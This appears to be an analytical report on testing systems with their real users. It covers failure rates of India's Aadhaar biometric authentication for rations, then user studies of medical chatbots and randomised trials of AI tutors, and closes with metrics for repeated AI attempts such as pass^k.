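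| Failure rate | Unit | Place and period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.232% | Apparently three enrolment error rates added together | India, 2012 |
| 1.3% | Ration cards | Delhi, March 2018 |
| 2.5% | Ration cards | Andhra Pradesh, 1–16 December 2017 |
| 5.0–9.1% | Transactions | India, 2013 to March 2018 |
| 12% | Authentications for government services | India, early 2018 |
| 49% | Unclear, possibly a share of grain | Jharkhand, 2016 |

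The lowest figure does not seem to come from field records. When the Supreme Court of India upheld the Aadhaar Act in September 2018, it put the authentication failure rate at 0.232%, according to Frontline's *Regime of rejection* (2018). That matches the sum of three error rates from earlier research on enrolment. UIDAI (2012) reported, based on 84 million enrolments, that its system had failed to enrol 0.14% of people and had missed 0.035% of duplicates (people enrolling a second time). Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* gives the third rate from the same research, the 0.057% of newcomers whom the system wrongly flagged as duplicates.

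These three rates add up to exactly 0.232%, so the court's figure very probably came from adding them. The sum is meaningless, because the rates have different denominators and a missed duplicate doesn't exclude anyone. None of the three measures what happens when an enrolled person presses a finger on a ration shop's scanner. The government's lawyers also told the court that the biometric system was over 99.86% accurate, a figure equal to 100% minus the failure-to-enrol rate.

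The highest figure is also doubtful. Frontline cites the government's 2016 Economic Survey for authentication failure rates of 49% in Jharkhand and 37% in Rajasthan. But according to Scroll.in, the economist Jean Drèze had calculated that cardholders in Jharkhand's Ranchi district received 49% of the grain they were entitled to. The Survey may have misreported that share as a failure rate, although the match could be a coincidence.

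Two sources can correctly report failure rates of 2.5% and 12% if they use different denominators. Kadapa's rate was twice its state's average for some other reason, since both figures count cards over the same fortnight. The different counting periods may explain part of the gap between Andhra Pradesh and Delhi, because a household has more chances to authenticate in a full month than in 16 days. Comparing the rates also requires knowing whether a card that failed on Monday and passed on Tuesday counts as a failure.

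### Impostors and false successes

The ministry argued in its 2018 answer to parliament that a "No" from the server "does not amount to failed authentication", since the person might be an impostor, or might have placed the finger wrongly or entered the wrong Aadhaar number. UIDAI's chief executive made a similar point in an interview with Scroll.in.

A good system should reject impostors, as the argument says, but people who place a finger badly or mistype a number are genuine users, and the system has still turned them away. Impostors are also unlikely to account for most of the rejections. In early 2018, 6.5% of transactions did not match. If impostors had made 1% of the requests and the system had rejected them all, it would still have rejected about 5.6% of genuine requests. Impostors would have to make about one request in 15 to account for all the rejections.

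A successful match also doesn't prove that the user received the full ration. An activist told Frontline that some shopkeepers had falsely claimed that authentication had failed, and that others had handed over less than they owed. The server's log would show a success in both cases.

Workarounds by staff and relatives can also hide a failure. The Wire describes Devaki Bai, an 80-year-old in Delhi who went without rations for most of 2023 because the system no longer recognised her fingerprints. Iris recognition also failed, after cataract surgery. Eventually an activist got a representative added to collect her grain. If the representative's fingerprint matches every month, the household will appear in the log to have no problem.

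### Network and paperwork failures

In Andhra Pradesh, biometric mismatches caused about 92% of the recorded failures, or roughly 86,500 cards. The rest failed for reasons such as an invalid Aadhaar number or missing biometric data in the central database. That breakdown covers only households whose cards reached the authentication stage, so it overstates the share of all lost rations caused by mismatches.

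Network failures are one reason a request might never arrive. In Delhi, Singh and Chhatre found that ration shops' machines often could not reach the state's server on the busiest days. UIDAI's service answered 97% of successful fingerprint and iris requests within two seconds, but that figure leaves out requests that never reached it. Frontline describes a Rajasthan village where everyone had to walk uphill to authenticate because the ration shop had poor reception.

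A backup method can have its own failures. Delhi's shops also accepted a one-time password sent to a phone, which failed 18% of the time, compared with 0.5% for fingerprints and 2% for irises. The password's rate may be higher partly because some people turned to it after their fingerprints had failed. But a password does not depend on the condition of anyone's skin, so its failures need to be counted separately and fixed differently.

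Paperwork failures happen before anyone touches a scanner. An office may have no Aadhaar number linked to a household's card, or may have cancelled the card. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* recounts how Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old in Jharkhand, starved to death in 2017 after her family's rations were cancelled because of an Aadhaar-related failure. A better fingerprint algorithm would not restore a cancelled card. In a case of failure at the scanner, activists reported that Chunni Devi, a 75-year-old woman in Rajasthan, starved after her husband's biometrics failed to match on five consecutive days.

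Official answers to parliament often group these causes together. When asked about the 12% failure rate, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology listed worn fingerprints, badly placed fingers and network errors without saying how common each was.

### A randomised trial in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how biometric checks affect genuine users comes from an experiment that measured the benefits people received. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the introduction of fingerprint checks at ration shops in Jharkhand, in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. The state government introduced the checks in some randomly chosen sub-districts before others, and the researchers then surveyed households in both groups. Because the order was random, the checks are the likely cause of any clear difference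 between the groups.

On average, the checks made little difference to the value of the food people received, though it cost them slightly more to collect. But households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand lost about 10% of their benefits. If, for example, such households were a fifth of the total and the others lost nothing, the average would fall by only 2%, which a survey might not detect.

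A log of fingerprint matches would have been little help in finding these households, because the server has nothing to check when a household has no linked number. The type of failure also matters, because the most clearly affected group had a paperwork problem that an office could have fixed before the machines arrived.

The checks alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing between the government and households. Jharkhand later began using the shops' transaction records to decide how much grain to send them. Corruption then fell, but so did the benefits households received. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The evidence for the later stage is weaker because the state did not randomise it. Their estimate also covers all the reforms, so it does not measure how many people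 had unreadable fingerprints.

### Evidence on who fails

Authentication logs could show which groups fail most often, but UIDAI does not publish figures by age, according to The Wire, and the ministry told parliament that UIDAI kept no figures by state. The available evidence is therefore indirect.

The strongest administrative record comes from India's national auditor. According to The Wire, the auditor found that UIDAI made over 30 million biometric updates in one year, 73% of them (about 22 million) "voluntary". That category included people whose authentication had repeatedly failed and people whose biometrics UIDAI had captured badly at enrolment. Lasting problems therefore appear to be common, but the category may include updates for other reasons, and the figures are not broken down by age or occupation.

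UIDAI's admissions are good evidence about causes, since it has little reason to exaggerate its own failures. A media manager at its Ranchi office told The Wire that age, field work and carrying loads can erase or change fingerprints. In July 2025, members of a parliamentary committee raised the problem of worn fingerprints among labourers and changed irises among elderly people. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that UIDAI acknowledged persistent problems and said it was upgrading its systems.

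Reetika Khera and Amod Moharil interviewed 288 people at Aadhaar centres in Delhi. Of those excluded by authentication errors, 40% had to visit more than once to correct their data. The survey shows how hard errors are to fix, but it can't show how common they are, because people go to these centres when they need something done.

Anecdotes are the weakest evidence of how often failures happen, but they can show how a failure happens and how long it lasts. Sukra Oram, a farm worker in her eighties in Odisha, could not straighten her fingers enough to use the scanner, and went without rations or a pension for the last 16 months of her life. A shop operator in Jharkhand told The Wire that several authentications failed every month, especially among village elders, even after he cleaned their fingers with sanitiser. In Delhi, an activist told Frontline that coal stains kept machines from reading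 the fingerprints of people who iron clothes for a living. LibTech India's *Report on 2 day consultation on Aadhaar* (2026) describes continuing exclusions in rural and tribal areas, but these accounts come from groups that look for such cases.

Together, this evidence makes it very likely that older people and manual workers fail more often than others, but it does not show how much more often.

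The Andhra Pradesh records give some evidence on whether the same households fail repeatedly. Singh and Chhatre found 5,264 cards that failed in both November and December. If the November rate was also 2.5% and the two months' failures were unrelated, about 2,350 cards would have failed twice. The actual number was more than double that, but it implies a within-person correlation, measured here by card, of only about 0.03.

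The correlation between cards' monthly results is close to zero, but some people may still fail repeatedly, as a few did in the fingerprint studies. A card belongs to a household, so a family that knows the grandmother's prints don't work can send her grandson the next month. An elderly person living alone may fail every time she tries, but once a household gives up and stops making requests, the log records no more failures for it.

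### The official defence and the 2026 rules

The government's main defence is that no one should lose benefits because of a failed match. The Attorney General told the Supreme Court that people whose authentication failed after more than one attempt could show their Aadhaar card instead. UIDAI had issued a circular on handling exceptions in October 2017, and a 2016 regulation already required organisations using Aadhaar to have a backup method. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Biometric Authentication Failures* (2018), the food department had also told states not to deny anyone rations because of poor biometrics or a bad connection.

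If these instructions worked, the 94,030 failures in Andhra Pradesh could have meant a few minutes of extra paperwork for most households. But according to the same answer to parliament, the food department had no figures on failed authentications and would have to collect them from the states. In January 2019, the Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food and Public Distribution (2019) said that nobody had yet studied the effect of biometric authentication on the ration system. The government therefore could not show how often the exceptions worked. According to The India Forum, the Supreme Court treated authentication failures as "disputed questions of fact" and declined to examine what they meant under the constitution.

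Since 1 October 2026, India has required biometric authentication for subsidised cooking gas refills, according to Burt's *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory* (2026). Two weeks later, however, the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment published a notification on alternatives. The Hindi newspaper Patrika's article *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026) reports that if biometrics fail, officials must immediately check other documents and may not refuse a benefit solely because of a machine's error. People without an Aadhaar number can use documents such as a voter card, ration card or bank passbook. The notification also promises staff training and an investigation of any complaint that an official wrongly turned someone away.

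A different ministry runs the ration system, so the notification may not change what happens in ration shops. To find out whether the notification works anywhere, officials would have to record each use of an alternative document. Complaints alone would miss people who don't know about the rule or can't afford another trip.

### How few services can check

Many operators elsewhere could not check their estimates either. In early 2025, the UK's OfDIA surveyed every certified digital identity service and received answers from 47 live ones, 44 of which used biometrics. It reports that 41% had information on how accurate their biometrics were for different demographic groups.

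OfDIA describes the denominator of its 41% figure in two ways, once as services that use biometrics and once as all services. Only the first is consistent with the figure, because 18 of the 44 services that use biometrics is 41%, while no whole number out of all 47 services rounds to 41%. The 2024 figure was 30%, which fits 11 of all 37 services surveyed that year. If it was calculated that way, the comparison mixes two denominators, and the rise among services that used biometrics would be from about 31% to 41%.

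No service said its biometrics were untested for bias, and 32 reported operational tests for bias. Accuracy figures by group were available from 18 services, so at least 14 of the 32 had none, though some of their suppliers may hold the results. The 18 may have got their figures from a laboratory rather than from their own users, so probably fewer than 18 could compare a laboratory estimate with field results.

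Other gaps would make field checks difficult. Only 66% of the services recorded how many people dropped out before finishing, down from 73% the year before. Just over half collected any demographic data, mostly names, birth dates, addresses and nationalities, and very few asked about ethnicity. Privacy rules are part of the reason, and services are not officially required to collect such data solely for inclusion reporting. A service can still learn about groups by interviewing a sample of its users.

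### A procedure for logs

In daily use, the pension office needs the same records as a tester. It has to link every attempt to a person and a transaction, and record an outcome for each visit. Each pensioner's code has to stay the same if the pensioner uses a different finger, visits another branch or sends a relative. Clerks record every override, and server errors have their own error code so that nobody counts them as failed matches.

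At the end of the month, the office compares the log with the list of everyone due a pension to find the people who made no attempt. Staff then call or visit a random sample of them and a random sample of the people who tried but never matched. Suppose the office has 20,000 pensioners and gets these results.

| Result in the log | Pensioners | Sample | Genuine users shut out, in the sample | Estimated total |
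|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 18,400 | – | – | – |
| Tried but never matched | 600 | 200 | 190 | 570 |
| Made no attempt | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 500 |

The other 10 people in the first sample were impostors or relatives without permission to collect. In the second sample, 100 people had given up because the scanner had rejected them in earlier months, and the rest had died, moved away or not needed to come.

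The log alone gives a failure rate of 600 out of 19,000, or 3.2%, which is below the office's limit of 5%. Including the interview findings raises the estimate to 1,070 out of 19,470 genuine users, or 5.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.2% to 5.8%. The comparison with the original test is rough, because the test measured single visits and some of these users gave up months ago. Still, the office would be wrong to conclude from its log that it had met the limit.

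The interviewers also ask whether and how each person the system rejected was eventually paid. Interviewing a smaller sample of people who matched can show whether any of them left without their money.

Interviews can supply the missing group data too. The failure rate for a group is:

overall failure rate × (group's share of people shut out ÷ group's share of all genuine users)

If former manual labourers make up 45% of the people shut out but only 15% of genuine users, their failure rate is 5.5% × (45 ÷ 15), or 16.5%. That is more than three times the limit the office set for every group.

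## Testing general AI systems with the people who will use them

A general AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent, is a model that people use for many kinds of task, whereas a pension office's scanner does one job. A good laboratory score can mislead buyers of either in much the same way. For a general AI system, the score usually comes from complete, carefully written questions, but real users describe a problem in their own words, leave things out and may misread the reply.

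### Three kinds of test

A benchmark, which is a fixed set of written questions with known answers, corresponds to a technology evaluation. The most widely used medical benchmark is MedQA, which takes its questions from licensing exams.

A study that gives set tasks to recruited users corresponds to a scenario evaluation. *StudentBench* (2026), for example, compared AI tutoring, human tutoring and no tutoring for students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *StudentBench* calls AI and human tutoring equivalent, but its statistical test allowed for a difference of up to 0.25 standard deviations of test scores in either direction. A gain of that size moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile and is as large as the whole benefit of some successful tutoring programmes.

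A trial in real use corresponds to an operational evaluation. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, researchers randomly assigned clinical officers in 103 clusters to work with or without an AI assistant, and analysed 9,702 patient visits. Unlike a gate's log, a randomised trial has a control group, which shows what would have happened without the system.

In a general AI system, the conversation is the counterpart of biometric capture. A person has to notice the relevant facts, put them into words and then make sense of the reply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a patient's own account and a question that a model can answer well. (LLMs are large language models, the technology behind chatbots.) Doctors close this gap by taking a history, but benchmark questions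 already include one. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history agreed with the final one for 66 of 80 new patients.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on this gap in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They recruited 1,298 UK adults through an online panel and randomly assigned them to one of three chatbots or to a control group, whose members could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's.

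Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios about a person with symptoms, such as a persistent headache. They had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it included any condition on their combined list. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group and gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

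| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

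On average, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time. A relevant condition came up in 69% of the conversations with users, and the rate fell by at least another 34 points in the users' final answers. The larger drop therefore came after a relevant condition had been mentioned.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

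Users also had difficulty choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Users' final lists were hardly better, with 39% of the conditions correct.

The drop from 95% to about a third probably exaggerates how much the conversation reduced accuracy. Users listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that listed several would have had more chances to include a correct one. The choice of care is a fairer comparison, because people and models each had to pick one of five options. The gap on that choice was about 12 percentage points on average, and for Llama 3 it could have been due to chance.

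Comparing chatbot users with the control group is a better way to judge whether the chatbots helped. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

People who are really ill might do better, because they know their own symptoms and have more reason to be careful, or worse, because they may be frightened and nobody has written out their symptoms for them. The published rates also leave out some failures. Bean and colleagues replaced 98 participants because GPT-4o or Llama 3 never responded, the chatbot equivalent of a failure to acquire. If the groups were of similar size, that was about 13% of the people assigned to those two models. The connection between the study's platform and the models caused these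 failures, so they may not occur in a finished product, but a tester should still report them.

### How well other tests predicted the results

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without users would have revealed the same problem. They scored the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well users did on the same topics. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Some of the mismatch is noise because some topics had few questions (only six concerned tinnitus), but noise would not make the exam scores consistently higher than the users' scores.

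Simulated users are a more realistic alternative. The researchers told one LLM to play a patient without medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They did much better than the real users on both measures.

Simulated patients and people also had trouble with different scenarios. If the simulation had been accurate, people would have scored about 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, giving a regression slope near 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care and between −0.17 and −0.01 for the conditions. The margins of error were wide, but none reached 1.

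Simulated patients also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Real groups are seldom so uniform, and a tester interested in subgroups needs to see the variation.

### Would better models cope?

The models in this experiment date from 2024, and far stronger ones are now available. A good enough model might work out what a vague message means, ask for missing details and give an answer that nobody could misread. There is a precedent in biometrics: in the kiosk study, a newer detector found every face in photographs where an old one had failed.

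More medical knowledge would have done little to help users name the conditions, since the models already named a relevant one 95% of the time when tested alone. Models that scored higher in those tests also didn't have better conversations with users. Command R+ scored lowest of the three on conditions but mentioned a relevant one to users slightly more often than the others, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. Better medical judgement could directly help users choose the right level of care, which the models alone identified only 56% of the time on average.

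*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that the problem lies in how developers train LLMs, because learning to continue a text teaches a model to extend what is there, not to notice what is missing, such as a symptom the patient forgot to mention. This explanation fits the transcripts, but it does not show that the weakness is permanent. Developers can make models ask questions. When Google set up its Gemini model as a school tutor, 76% of the model's messages were guiding questions. Noticing a missing symptom is harder than leading a pupil towards a known answer, but it seems that training could improve this skill.

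Some users already benefit a great deal from LLMs. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with an LLM picked the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. But the students had medical training, and all those given the LLM had used one before. The cases and the model also differed from those in the study of the public, so we cannot attribute the difference in results to training alone.

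*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes tests of models chosen to resemble the current ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The tests check whether the models ask the key questions first, correct a patient's unsafe plan and express the right amount of doubt. These are the right things to test, but they cover only the model's half of the conversation.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Bean and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models and members of the public, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed. It has probably narrowed, because developers can work on getting models to ask better questions and give clearer answers, but a higher benchmark score cannot show by how much.

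### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities provide better evidence from real use. Three large randomised trials reported in 2026, and their results point in different directions.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built maths lessons around Gemini and pupils used it in pairs. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studies Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the Khan Academy practice website, in remedial maths sessions in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a test at the University of Maryland of an assistant built on GPT-4o.

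| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 schools | Pupils behind in maths, in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Unit randomised | 48 classrooms | 53 year groups within schools | 30 instructors |
| How much they used it | 69% reached the requested 12 hours | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
| Average effect of being offered it | +0.26 SD after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.29 SD in all courses, −0.37 SD between sections of the same course |

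In Tennessee, 96% of the pupils whose messages the researchers analysed tried Khanmigo at least once, but the median pupil consulted it in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake. A mathematical question or a step of reasoning appeared in 14.5% of messages. Most of the rest were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk". Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could use it as a good tutor, but "most students don't use it that way".

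The gains were about what would be expected from Khan Academy without the AI, based on other research. The trial could not isolate the AI tutor's contribution because pupils in the control group were also practising, often with other software.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the organisation's founder, wrote that he wanted to "anchor on" a gain of 0.14 SD, the implied effect of a full year of active participation. That estimate comes from the second and more successful year. Over both years, the gain was 0.09 SD for participants and 0.06 SD for everyone assigned to the programme. All three estimates are legitimate for different questions, but a school deciding whether to buy the tutor for all its pupils needs the 0.06 SD figure.

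The Maryland result is harder to believe. Bartanen, an education researcher, points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that so little use should have had almost no effect. If the loss of 0.37 SD had come entirely from the 15% who used the assistant, their grades would have dropped by about 2.5 SD, enough to move an average student close to the bottom of the class. Access might instead have changed how instructors taught, which would affect everyone, or the two sets of instructors might have differed by chance.

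There is a serious possibility that the result is due to chance, because the university randomised instructors instead of students. If the grades of students with the same instructor had a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size would be about 270 instead of 2,379. The estimate for all courses was also only marginally significant (p < 0.10). The abstract of the October 2026 working paper, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, omits that estimate and gives only the larger one.

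The trial also does not show that AI harms university students in general. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant in tutoring mode, and about 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and scores rose by 0.32 SD on assessments taken without it, mostly supervised paper exams.

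### Differences between groups of students

The Sierra Leone trial gives the fullest results by group. The table shows the differences in benefit between groups, with approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Difference in benefit (SD) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each extra SD in maths at the start | +0.195 | 0.07 to 0.32 |
| Grade 8 compared with grade 7 | +0.429 | 0.15 to 0.71 |
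| Each extra SD in English reading at the start | −0.027 | −0.15 to 0.09 |
| Girls compared with boys | +0.083 | −0.10 to 0.27 |
| Older than expected for the grade | +0.041 | −0.10 to 0.18 |

Pupils who were already good at maths gained the most. According to the fitted model, a pupil one SD above the average starting score gained about 0.45 SD, and a pupil one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. The average gain of 0.26 SD describes neither pupil well.

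The estimate for grade 7 was a small loss of 0.08 SD, while grade 8 gained 0.35 SD. Only 16 of the classrooms were in grade 7, so the loss may not be real, but there is no sign that the younger pupils benefited. The two patterns may have the same cause, because both grades took the same test and the pupils with the highest starting scores were therefore probably mostly in grade 8.

Weak English readers benefited about as much from the lessons as stronger ones. Pupils at the lowest level on the reading test gained only 0.03 SD less than the others from completing the requested hours, though the margin of error is about 0.26 SD either way. Google and Fab AI still suspect that reading is a barrier for pupils who start behind. The lesson plan may have hidden this barrier, because teachers wrote the opening prompts and a weak reader could rely on a partner. The same pupil might struggle when using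 a phone alone at home.

Pupils in this trial typed, so it did not test how well AI tutors understand different accents or spoken dialects. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a tutor called Goblins that could talk in English, Spanish and six other languages. Schools in Arizona offered it to 6,000 pupils, and it seemed to reach English learners and pupils with disabilities, who are often hard to engage. Pupils who used it regularly scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study was not randomised, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

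For other groups, the evidence is weaker. Oreopoulos and Low found no differences by pupils' characteristics, but their estimates could rule out only large ones. Liu and colleagues report losses more than twice as large among students whose parents had not been to university as among other students. Their trial could not establish its average effect with confidence, and its estimates of how the effect varies are even less reliable, but the difference is worth testing again. Bean and colleagues accepted only English speakers, so their results do not cover patients who would have to describe their symptoms in a language they barely know.

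None of these differences is a failure rate. Anyone can see whether an office gate opens, but nobody can observe how much a particular pupil would have learned without the tutor. An average gain of 0.26 SD could mean that every pupil gained a little, or that some gained a lot and others fell behind. In Sierra Leone, researchers could not link conversations to pupils' test scores because pupils shared tablets. India's ration card records have a similar limitation, since they identify households instead of people.

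### Where the comparison with biometrics breaks down

Chatbot answers are harder to score than judgments about whether two photographs show the same person, because many questions have no single right answer and doctors often disagree about a patient. Bean and colleagues revised their scenarios until three doctors agreed, which makes the results easy to score but leaves out the ambiguous complaints that people may most want help with.

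A chatbot also has no single threshold, and the nearest equivalent is how cautious its advice is. A chatbot that sends everyone to hospital will never miss an emergency, but it will also send people who only have colds. Testers therefore need to report overestimates and underestimates of urgency separately, just as they report false matches and false non-matches. In the medical study, people in all four groups tended to underestimate urgency.

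Because one system serves many tasks, its average error rate also depends on which tasks the tester chose. A good result on ten medical scenarios is weak evidence of how the system will handle a rare disease, and no evidence of how it will handle a tax return. Nobody could test every use, so a buyer has to name the few that matter most.

The product can change during the test. Pupils in Sierra Leone used Gemini 2.5 Pro for six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for three, because Google let the usual update go ahead. This made the test realistic, but the result cannot be attributed to either model alone. Gate suppliers also update their software, but a chatbot's developer can replace the model for everyone overnight.

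The way people use a product can also change over time. In the Sierra Leone trial, conversations aimed at getting the answer fell from 25% of messages in the first week to 1% by late November, then rose to 6% in the last week. Pupils may have learned to use the tutor better, or teachers may have written better prompts. In Tennessee, by contrast, pupils used the tutor no more after Khan Academy made it open automatically in January 2026. A test with new users can therefore be too pessimistic for one product and about right for another.

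The setting in which people use an AI can matter as much as the model. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most encouraging results when the AI was part of a routine that made pupils practise until they had mastered the material, although the gains on a later test were only marginally significant. Testing the model in a plain chat window therefore leaves out part of the product that a school will buy.

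### Designing a study before release

Suppose a health service wants to offer a chatbot that tells people what kind of care they need, and the chatbot has excellent benchmark scores. Before releasing it, the service can run a study like Bean and colleagues', with a few changes.

**Who to recruit.** The service sets a separate quota for each group it is worried about, such as people over 75, people who left school early and people who speak English as a second language. An online panel will miss many of them, so the service also recruits at surgeries and community centres. Volunteers for AI studies can differ greatly from the people who most need help. The Hechinger Report describes a tutoring trial in Taiwan in which all the participants had signed up for an optional programming course and many had highly educated parents.

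Finding out whether the chatbot helps one group less than another takes a large sample. Suppose it raises the share of right decisions from 40% to 50% among fluent English speakers and leaves it at 40% among others. The earlier formula for comparing two rates works here if the tester adds up *p*(1 − *p*) for all four combinations of group and method:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25 + 0.24 + 0.24) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 760

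That is 760 people in each combination, or about 3,050 in total. If the service cannot test that many, it can at least report each group's rate with its margin of error.

Staff base the tasks on common complaints and a few dangerous ones that resemble them. A written scenario gives people words to copy, so it is better to show them a short film of someone with the symptoms, or to ask them to describe an illness they have had, if a doctor can check the answer against their records. People type or speak in the language they would use at home. Some tasks should have no agreed answer. For those, several doctors can judge the final decisions without knowing which method each person used.

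The test compares a group that uses the chatbot with a control group that does whatever it would normally do. To separate trouble with asking questions from trouble with reading the replies, the service can also have nurses do one of these tasks for users.

| | Participant decides from the reply | Nurse decides from the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Participant describes the problem | Ordinary use | Shows the effect of misread replies |
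| Nurse describes the problem | Shows the effect of poor descriptions | Close to testing the model alone |

If results improve mainly when a nurse describes the problem, the chatbot needs to ask better questions. If they improve mainly when a nurse reads the reply, it needs to give clearer advice. The remedy may differ between groups, so the service makes this comparison for each group.

**What to record.** The record for each conversation should let the tester find the stage at which it failed.

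| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before the conversation | Who declined, who could not log in, and why |
| Description | The person's first message, and which important facts it left out |
| Questions | What the chatbot asked, and whether the answers filled the gaps |
| Reply | Whether the right advice appeared, and what else appeared with it |
| Decision | What the person decided to do, and whether that was too cautious or not cautious enough |
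| Throughout | Model version, device, language, time taken, and whether the person gave up |

Test results should include people who give up. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a quick trial of an AI tutor for science exams in which 33% of the control group and 28% of the tutored group never took the final test. The tutor helped more than the reported 0.33 SD if the students missing from the control group were mostly weak, and less if they were mostly strong. When someone gives up on a symptom chatbot, the service should count it as a failure unless the person found help elsewhere.

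Whenever the developer changes the model, the service can send the saved first messages to the new version and check whether it asks for the missing facts. This takes little work, like running new face recognition software on saved photographs, but it cannot show how people would respond to the new version's questions. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that simulated users would be a poor substitute for real ones. Before the new version reaches patients, a smaller study can check those responses in new participants, drawn mainly from the groups that did worst the first time.

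## Reporting repeated failures of general AI systems by user

In a study before release, most participants use a chatbot once or twice, but a customer may use it every day. An LLM's output is partly random, so the same request can succeed one day and fail the next. As with biometric gates, however, trying again may not work for every user who gets a bad result.

### Two scores for repeated tries

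Testers summarise repeated tries in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* tries at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated shoppers and airline passengers. If a tester runs a task *n* times and *c* runs succeed, the estimates for that task are:

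pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose an agent completes a refund in three of five runs. Three of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30%. One pair contains two failures and the other nine contain at least one success, so pass@2 is 90%. The tester then averages each score over all the tasks.

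Pass@k suits a programmer who can run automatic tests on every attempt and keep the one that works. Pass^k suits a shop whose AI agent handles the same kind of refund all day, because each customer gets one chance. It also suits someone who has a chatbot produce the same report every month and doesn't check it. Pass@k is misleading when the user can't recognise a success. A patient who gets five different diagnoses from five tries benefits little from one of them being right.

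Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 give both scores. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) covers 17 programming tasks in engineering simulation, and *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) covers financial auditing. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) covers 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, each run 20 times.

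| Tasks and model | Tries (*k*) | Success on one try | At least one of *k* | All *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific programming, Claude Opus 5 | 3 | – | 96.5% | 77.1% |
| Financial auditing, Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% | 44% |
| Financial auditing, GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 44% | 76% | 13% |
| Business tasks, Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |

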